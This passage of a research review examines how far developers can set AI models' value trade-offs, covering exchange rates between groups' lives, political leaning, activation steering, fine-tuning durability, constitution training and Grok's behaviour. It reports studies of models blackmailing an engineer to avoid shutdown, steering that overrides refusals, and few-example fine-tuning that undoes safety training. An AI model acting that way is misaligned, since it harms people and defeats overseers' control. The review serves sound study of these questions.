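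SFT is the most predictable of these methods, but it amplifies imbalances in the training data, so a developer who misjudges the balance by ten points could end up with a model that clearly leans to one side. A model could also score 0.5 by firmly taking the Democratic side on half the questions and the Republican side on the other half, so that score doesn't show that the model is neutral on each question.

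These removal tests used only questions that the training data covered. They also kept the answer options in the order used in training, so the second round of SFT may partly have replaced one habit of picking option numbers with another. That would correct the score but do little to change the political slant of the model's essays.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Steering changes a model's choices without further training. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait and add it while the model runs. The parameters stay the same, so the effect disappears when the steering stops.

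Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents how much a model favours something. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, drawing on 6,000 tasks that ranged from mathematics problems to harmful requests. After fitting a utility to each task, they trained a simple formula to predict the utilities from the activations x at the end of each request:

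predicted utility = w · x + b.

The list of weights w is the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the models' utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. For topics left out of the training, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87, so the formula doesn't rely solely on recognising popular topics.

To test whether the vector also affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for the words of the first task and subtracted it from those for the second. As they varied the amount added from −6% to +6% of the activations' average size, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

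This is more precise control over a choice than any of the training experiments achieved, but the vector doesn't represent a fixed set of values. A prompt can have a chatbot adopt a persona other than its usual helpful assistant. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, its utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with its usual ones. The formula's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24. If the formula had learned only the assistant's preferences, that correlation should have been about −0.15.

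The clearest change appeared in a comparison of 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics. The formula's scores for the harmful tasks averaged 4.52 points lower than for the harmless ones under the assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The vector therefore seems to track whatever the current persona favours, although the modest correlation of 0.24 suggests that personas share only part of the mechanism. Steering also worked under six other personas, raising the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%. In open-ended writing, adding the vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil.

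The vector is only partly useful for correcting a bias, because it can raise or lower how much the model favours a particular option but contains no information about how different nationalities should compare. A developer would have to apply the right amount of it to the words describing the disfavoured group every time the group came up. A correction tuned for the assistant persona might be too large or too small when a user asks the model to play a character. Steering along the same direction also had the side effect of overriding Gemma's refusals of harmful requests.

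The method also doesn't work on every model. The vector predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, but steering Qwen with it produced no comparable effect. Gilg and colleagues also compared the normal Qwen assistant with a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, and found that a formula trained on either one barely predicted the other's preferences. Character-trained versions of a small Llama model did share some preference information, so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. But a developer can't assume that a vector will still work after further training.

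Other researchers have tried to steer how models resolve particular conflicts between values. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) give each value, such as helpfulness or honesty, a position in a shared set of directions, and use the difference between two positions to predict which value the model will favor. Steering along these differences shifted Qwen2.5-7B's trade-offs in the intended direction for all eight value pairs tested. This comes closer to adjusting how much of one value a model gives up for another, though a shift in the right direction can still be too large or too small.

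*Where Paths Split* (2026) shows how large such a miss can be. Its method sets a model's moral reasoning to favour utilitarian answers, based on an act's consequences, or deontological answers, based on duties and rules. The table gives the strength of each model's utilitarian tendency, from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Default | Set to utilitarian | Set to deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
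| Vicuna | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5 | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

The deontological setting made models more deontological, but Vicuna became less utilitarian than its default when set to be utilitarian. The paper describes Vicuna's result as a milder response and concludes that this control reliably pushes models towards the chosen framework. A developer who compared only the two settings would see a 45-point gap and might not notice that the utilitarian setting had moved Vicuna in the wrong direction.

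### Why equal scores can differ in stability

A developer also needs to know whether a repaired model will stay repaired. Liu and colleagues tried to undo the party leanings of 297 Llama models in five ways:

- They added a statement that most people or researchers give the opposing party's answer, or simply mentioned that answer.
- They told the model to ignore the question and output the number of the opposing answer.
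- They steered its activations towards the opposing party.
- They halved the change that the last stage of training had made to its parameters.
- They trained it further on 40 examples of the opposing party's answers, using other questions.

The flip rate is the share of answers that switch to the opposing party, out of those that matched the model's favoured party beforehand. The table gives average flip rates for models trained in two stages.

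| Leaning after first stage | Final leaning | Models | Endorsement | Instruction | Steering | Last update halved | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 23 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Republican | Democratic | 8 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 20 | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Democratic | Republican | 9 | 2% | 6% | 23% | 48% | 35% |
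| Balanced | Democratic | 15 | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Balanced | Republican | 15 | 2% | 10% | 16% | 11% | 36% |

Halving the last update flipped 59% of answers in models whose Republican leaning had been reversed, but none in models that had kept it. Two models with the same score can respond this differently if they had different leanings before the last update. Suppose each stage of training adds to the log-odds of the Democratic answer. One model starts at 0 and gains 2 in its last stage. Another starts at −4, which is strongly Republican, and gains 6. Both end at 2 and give the Democratic answer 88% of the time. If we halve the last gain, the first model falls to 1 and still leans Democratic, but the second falls to −1 and leans Republican again, because its last stage had outweighed the old leaning without removing it.

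Effects in real networks don't add up this neatly, but the pattern in the table fits the example. The result also depends on which method reversed the preference. Among the models that went from Republican to Democratic, halving the update flipped 94% of answers when DPO had made the change and 38% when SFT had. Among those that went from Democratic to Republican, it flipped 59% with DPO and 39% with SFT. SFT seems to remove a leaning more thoroughly and more predictably, although each group had only three to five models.

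Few developers would deliberately halve an update, so the test with 40 examples is more realistic. After three stages of training, the 40 examples flipped 83% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, compared with 25% in those that had stayed Republican. The other two model families had similar results. Across all sequences, the examples flipped 55% of answers in Qwen models whose first leaning had later changed and 20% in those that had kept it, compared with 64% and 26% in OLMo models. A company that fine-tunes a repaired model on a small amount of slanted material could therefore undo much of the repair.

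The prompts gave almost the opposite result. Models that had gone from Republican to Democratic hardly responded to them, while models that had gone from balanced to Democratic followed the instruction to switch 39% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that a clear leaning after the first stage generally made a model resistant to prompts, even if later training had reversed that leaning. One possible reason is that SFT on one-sided data trains a model to answer from the question alone. Balanced data give two conflicting answers to the same question, so the model may learn to rely more on the rest of the prompt.

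A flip doesn't always indicate an unstable preference. A model that outputs "2" when told to is following instructions, which is normally what a developer wants. Stability also depends on the type of pressure. A repair would look nearly permanent if a developer tested it only with persuasive prompts.

The flip rate is least informative about models that training has brought back to balance, which are the ones a developer would most want to know about. Only two of the two-stage models went from Republican to balanced, and the formula counts only switches away from the side a model slightly favours. If a balanced model still leans slightly Republican, a relapse would turn some of its Democratic answers Republican, and the flip rate would not count those switches. The agreement score after each intervention would be a better measure for these models.

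### Training on written values

Developers can also train a model on a description of the character they want, such as Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). This might hold up better than training on individual answers, because the model could apply a general principle to questions the training didn't cover.

Anthropic's own experiments offer some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own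 ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and improved behaviour more on a broader assessment.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. Training on a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the models' behaviour kept improving during it.

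OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well, and another on documents about AI systems choosing badly. It then trained both copies to reason about mathematics and programming. On questions resembling the documents, the first copy still behaved better. On most of the chat tests, the two scored about the same, and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, neither differed clearly from a copy trained without such documents. On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better.

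The two results may be compatible. OpenAI used only one kind of fictional scenario and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic combined documents about Claude's intended character with other training towards the same goals. Its result shows that values taught through documents can survive when later training supports them, but a company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it for customer service provides no such support.

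Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested something closer to that case. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on 3,000 synthetic documents that encouraged compassion for animals, then gave it ordinary SFT on either general helpfulness or programming. On English questions about animals, the model scored 60.2% before SFT, 35.7% after the helpfulness data and 65.2% after the programming data. The difference also appeared in other languages, although all the SFT data were in English.

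They conclude that helpfulness training erodes values that a model learned earlier. The drop is large, but some of it may reflect worse answers in general, since the helpfulness data also lowered the model's score by 33 points on the benchmark's control questions and by 12 points on a separate English test of moral reasoning. Without a score for Llama before it saw the compassion documents, we can't tell how much of the documents' effect was left.

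Training on programming data sometimes lowered scores too. On the full multilingual set of questions about animals, the model scored 30.3% after GRPO on programming and 15.4% after GRPO on helpfulness. Judging by its separate English and non-English scores, it would have scored about 44% before GRPO. The two GRPO runs used different reward models, so the type of data may not be the only reason for the gap between them.

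Any repair may be vulnerable to a small amount of further fine-tuning. Seawell and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that ten adversarial examples could compromise a model's safety training, and that even harmless fine-tuning data could weaken it. *Open Character Training* (2025) reports somewhat better results for character. It trained three open models on written descriptions of 11 personas, tracked the changes through the models' choices, and found the trained characters more robust than ones created by prompting or steering. But prompting and steering don't change the model's parameters, so this comparison sets a low standard for durability.

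Another option is to introduce the values earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared small models trained on a written constitution from the start of pretraining with models trained on it only later. The two early models' priorities among values agreed with the constitution's 75% and 65% of the time, compared with 28% to 32% for the others. However, Claude Fable 5 judged what the constitution's priorities were, and it found a clear ranking for only half of the 16 types of value, so the scores depend on a few values at the top and bottom of the list.

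For an existing model, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes trying the cheapest corrections first and calling a value "pre-train locked" if none of them moves it far enough. The developer would then resume pretraining on documents that closely match the desired values, and reduce the share of documents that reinforce the unwanted ones. This would cost far more than another round of SFT, and it would require an inexpensive way to recognise values in a very large number of documents. The developer would then have to repeat the instruction training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Seawell and colleagues' results suggest that this step could weaken the new values.

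## What the differences between models show about developers' control

Laboratory experiments show that further training can change a model's preferences, at least on the questions a developer checks. It is harder to tell whether companies do this on purpose in the models they release, because they publish little about their training data. The wide differences between released models offer indirect evidence about developers' control. In October 2025, the exchange rate between South Asian and white lives was close to 1 to 1 in Grok 4 Fast and 799 to 1 in Kimi K2. Ability alone can't determine preferences, because models of similar ability have different rates. Something else about how developers build models must matter, and developers control most of that process.

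The differences between models show that other preferences are possible at a given level of ability, but not that developers control which ones a model ends up with. Developers make many decisions about data, annotators and training settings, and any of them could shift a preference that nobody was thinking about. For example, a company that buys a different collection of forum posts may change its model's preferences without choosing them. To show control, we would need evidence that a developer chose a target preference first and then trained a model to have it.

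### Why Grok 4 Fast's rates might be nearly equal

Grok 4 Fast is the most promising case of developer control. arctotherium believes that xAI intended the model's near-equal rates, because equal treatment of races and sexes matches the views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. If xAI didn't intend them, arctotherium suggests, they may come from training on posts from Musk's social network X, which may be more egalitarian than other companies' training data. The rates could also be a side effect of training for some other purpose, or result from how arctotherium ran the test.

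The closest thing to a public explanation is Musk's interview on Joe Rogan's podcast at the end of October 2025. In a machine-made transcript, Speak AI's *#2404*, Musk calls Grok "the only AI that actually weighed human lives equally". Rogan replies that this is "clearly something that's been programmed into it", and Musk says yes. Rogan could have meant Grok's equality or ChatGPT's bias, since Musk had just described both. Musk then says that models repeat beliefs from the internet unless their developers push for the truth. He mentions an immense effort to make Grok truthful and consistent, but doesn't describe a method or a target for exchange rates.

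xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is no more specific. It mentions safeguards for political objectivity and lists training methods in one sentence, but gives no target for trade-offs between groups. xAI could have trained against the published test, since Mazeika and colleagues had released their code seven months earlier. However, arctotherium added race, sex and immigration status to the test only after Grok 4 Fast came out, so near-equal exchange rates in those categories suggest something broader than memorised answers to the original questions. To confirm a deliberate target, xAI would have to publish it, along with exchange rates from before and after the training.

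The evidence that X posts have an effect is weak. Musk says that internet text pushes models towards bias and that xAI had to work against it. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, was close to other companies' models on Mazeika and colleagues' political map, so access to X doesn't seem to be enough to make a model unusual. But that map measured policy preferences, not how models value lives, and Grok 2 may have been trained on fewer posts. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the posts and one without.

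Political training could plausibly, in principle, affect a model's exchange rates as a side effect, because Phan and colleagues' training for balanced writing also made a small Qwen model's exchange rates more equal. xAI has a test that could have encouraged something similar. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes asking paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. A second model scores the difference in sentiment between the replies, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). Grok 4 averaged 0.36 with its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without.

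If xAI trained Grok 4 Fast to treat political opposites alike, these scores show little sign of it. The scores are hard to interpret, however, because a model that answers yes to one question and no to its mirror image is consistent, even though its two replies may well differ in sentiment.

The way arctotherium ran the test may explain a good deal. He reports running the models without reasoning, but says Grok 4 Fast cost him more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is odd because Grok 4 Fast was much cheaper per token. The programmer and blogger Willison gives its price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and a one-letter reply uses very few output tokens. Grok 4 Fast may in fact have reasoned before it answered. The safety instructions that xAI adds to requests, or a larger number of tests, could also have raised the bill.

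According to Mazeika, reasoning brings exchange rates much closer to 1, so it may explain some of Grok 4 Fast's equality. Willison notes that the same Grok 4 Fast parameters work with reasoning on or off, so running the test both ways would show how much of the equality depends on reasoning. Researchers would also have to test the other models with reasoning before calling Grok 4 Fast unusual.

xAI's added instructions might have affected the answers too. The catalogue entry Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists system prompts for political objectivity among the techniques used to align the model. If such a prompt was active during the test, the equality could be deliberate without being part of what the model learned in training, and it could disappear when xAI rewrote the prompt.

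A near-even rate can also hide a clear leaning. Suppose a model is so sensitive to numbers that it picks two people over one from the same group 99% of the time. With equal noise for every outcome, Thurstone's formula gives these results:

| Exchange rate | Choices favouring the preferred group at equal numbers |
|---|---|
| 1.01 to 1 | 51% |
| 1.3 to 1 | 81% |

Štandard's *Are AI models racist?* reports that one of Grok 4 Fast's rates between racial groups was 1.01 to 1, which is a tie however the rate is interpreted. But its rate between undocumented immigrants and ICE agents was 1.3 to 1, and it ranked the immigration categories in nearly the same order as Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4 Fast may therefore share much of Claude's leaning on immigration but respond more to the number of people saved. Comparing how often each model chooses each group when the numbers saved are equal would settle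 this.

There is too little evidence to settle on one explanation. The questions about measurement are the easiest to answer, and until someone answers them, Grok 4 Fast is weak evidence that a developer can set exchange rates on purpose.

### How xAI's other changes turned out

xAI has clearly tried to change Grok's answers on other subjects, with mixed results. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to correct it. By the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates instead, as eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* recounts. A change that fast probably came from new instructions, not from retraining. It shows that a developer can replace a particular answer quickly, which is much easier than changing a general leaning.

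The New York Times tested Grok's general leaning by asking it questions from an ideology survey over time. By July 11, 2025, according to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk's complaints about a "woke" Grok suggest that the goal was a general move to the right. If so, the updates failed to achieve it on many questions. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation between replies. Still, discrimination is closely related to exchange rates between races, so it is not obvious that xAI could have set those rates precisely two months later.

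Grok 4 Fast valued a year of Musk's life about as much as a year of a middle-class American's. Nobody appears to have published exchange rates between lives for later Grok models, but there is some evidence that they prefer Musk. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a demo by the nonprofit CivAI that covers 20 models. Almost all of them named Mahatma Gandhi as their favourite person, but the latest Grok models always named Musk. The preference may have changed between versions, or a question about favourites may measure something different from exchange rates.

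Grok has also contradicted itself on the value of lives. It wrote in a post on X that it would kill the world's roughly 16 million Jewish people rather than destroy Musk's brain, but it chose to destroy the brain when Gizmodo asked. Two replies can't establish a leaning in either direction, but they show why results from one version of the model and one kind of question can't support the broad claim that Grok weighs lives equally.

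### Siblings that differ and rivals that agree

OpenAI presumably had one fairness policy for GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Yet when asked about deaths, GPT-5 valued nationalities almost equally and the two smaller models did not. It seems more likely that OpenAI had no target for these trade-offs than that it missed one in at least two of the three models. The differences would then be unintended effects of size, data and training, though noise and flat slopes in the smallest model may account for part of them.

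Models from the same developer don't always differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from Anthropic, had similar rates on race. This isn't good evidence that Anthropic chose those rates, because two models can resemble each other from learning from the same data.

Nearly all the models that arctotherium tested put white people last, and all of them preferred saving women to saving men. Independent accidents would have led some models to favour white people and others to disfavour them, so the rival companies probably share a source of bias, such as text from the same websites, similar instructions to annotators, or training on one another's outputs.

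The developer's country doesn't seem to determine the direction of a model's bias. Trhlik and colleagues found that models from Mistral in France, Alibaba in China and Anthropic in the US all leaned towards countries of the Global South on matters of taste. The shared leaning on race has an exception, since Qwen3-14B valued white people above every other racial group before Phan and colleagues retrained it.

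Rival companies could also share an intention to stop their models from demeaning minorities, which is a common goal among developers. Training examples written for that purpose could make a model favor minorities instead of valuing groups equally. The companies would then have chosen the direction of the bias without choosing a rate of 20 to 1. arctotherium doubts that the companies, or most of their staff, would endorse the rates he measured.

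The effect of labels supports his view. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks undocumented immigrants differently when the question uses the label "illegal aliens", and no developer who wanted the model to favour or disfavour them would have aimed for that.

Researchers could separate the effect of pretraining text from that of annotators' judgements by measuring exchange rates after each stage of training. They can already do this with open models such as OLMo, but only the companies that develop commercial models can do it for those models.

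### What developers aim for and test

The aims that developers publish mostly concern how models discuss politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding Claude during training for replies that fit a list of written traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic then tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

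| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A model's political even-handedness is a poor guide to its exchange rates, and a developer can evidently do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but its exchange rates between races were far from equal. Grok 4 Fast had near-equal rates but scored badly on xAI's political test.

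The political tests also give conflicting results. Grok 4 scored nearly perfectly on Anthropic's test but showed noticeable bias on xAI's. No existing frontier model reached 50% on Phan and colleagues' stricter test. Anthropic acknowledges that models look less even-handed as a test covers more dimensions, and that its test mainly covers US politics and single replies. It also ran the Claude models with their system prompt and GPT-5 without one, which may explain some of the gap between their scores.

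OpenAI sets out how ChatGPT should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Miller reports that a spokesperson told Fox News that the model should "assume an objective point of view" and that fewer than 0.01% of responses show detectable political bias. If that figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, the rate among political replies could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 1,000 is political, for example, 0.01% of all replies would equal a tenth of the political ones. A bias toward one group over another is also hard to detect in single replies.

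None of these statements sets a target for trade-offs between groups of people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mainly on judgement rather than fixed weights. A general commitment to fairness might seem to imply a one-to-one rate, but developers have to measure how close a model comes to it.

Anthropic measures some preferences by having a model choose between two options at a time. Trhlik and colleagues cite one of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, in which such preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. However, the test covered only a narrow scenario about welfare.

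xAI's reporting on bias varies from model to model. The contents page of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which carries the company's newer name, lists a test of "Epistemic Bias". In the section on behaviour in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the company mentions neutrality but reports results only for honesty and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. Outsiders therefore can't follow one measure of bias from version to version.

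### What government buyers could check

The US government has tried to influence models' politics through its purchasing. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to put the principles into contracts and to obtain documents such as model cards from suppliers.

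The word "intentionally" fits these biases poorly. If unequal exchange rates are mostly by-products of training, a supplier could truthfully deny having built them in, and the model would still favour some groups. A system prompt would reveal an instruction to favour one group, but not a leaning the model learned from its data, and none of the model cards described above reports exchange rates.

A buyer would learn more by testing the model directly, as arctotherium recommends for organisations such as the US Department of Defense. He estimates that one experiment with reasoning would cost about $2,000, which is very little for a government department. The test should use the same system prompt and reasoning setting as the planned work, and should report how often the model chooses each option when the numbers are equal, as well as the exchange rate.

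Since preferences shift with the task, the buyer should also test the model on real decisions, for example by changing only the applicants' race or nationality in a set of grant applications. The buyer would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

### Whether equal rates are the right target

Musk presents equal weighting of lives as part of making an AI truthful. But how much weight to give different people is a value judgement, so accurate data can't establish that equal weighting is correct. That requires a moral argument, usually that race, sex and nationality don't make a person's life more or less worth saving.

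arctotherium accepts that there is no objective standard. He expects that the Department of Defense would endorse equality between races and sexes, but would probably prefer a model that values Americans above other nationalities, perhaps with a tier for allies. The case for this is that a government has special duties to its own citizens. An international aid agency could hardly use such a model, though, and companies sell the same models in many countries. One rate between nationalities is therefore unlikely to suit every customer.

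Others would reject equal rates because they think help should go first to the worst off, and they might accept a higher weight for people from poor countries. But that view supports a preference based on need, and nationality is only a rough proxy for need, so it would not justify a model valuing a rich Nigerian above a poor American.

Others would prefer that models not make these choices at all. A chatbot can usually decline, but software that ranks patients can't, so its developer has to decide which characteristics may affect the order. Age is a harder case than race because many people would save a child before a 90-year-old and wouldn't see that as a bias to remove.

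People also disagree about who should choose a model's values. CivAI warns that society has no consensus on what values AI should have. Mazeika and colleagues would leave the choice to a citizens' assembly. Anthropic leaves part of it to customers who build on Claude through its developer interface. They can configure Claude to reflect their own values if they comply with Anthropic's usage policy.

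arctotherium's proposal doesn't depend on settling any of this. He wants each company to decide what its models should value, publish the decision and try to meet its own standard. Companies could still choose different targets, but outsiders would be able to check whether a model's preferences match what its developer chose.
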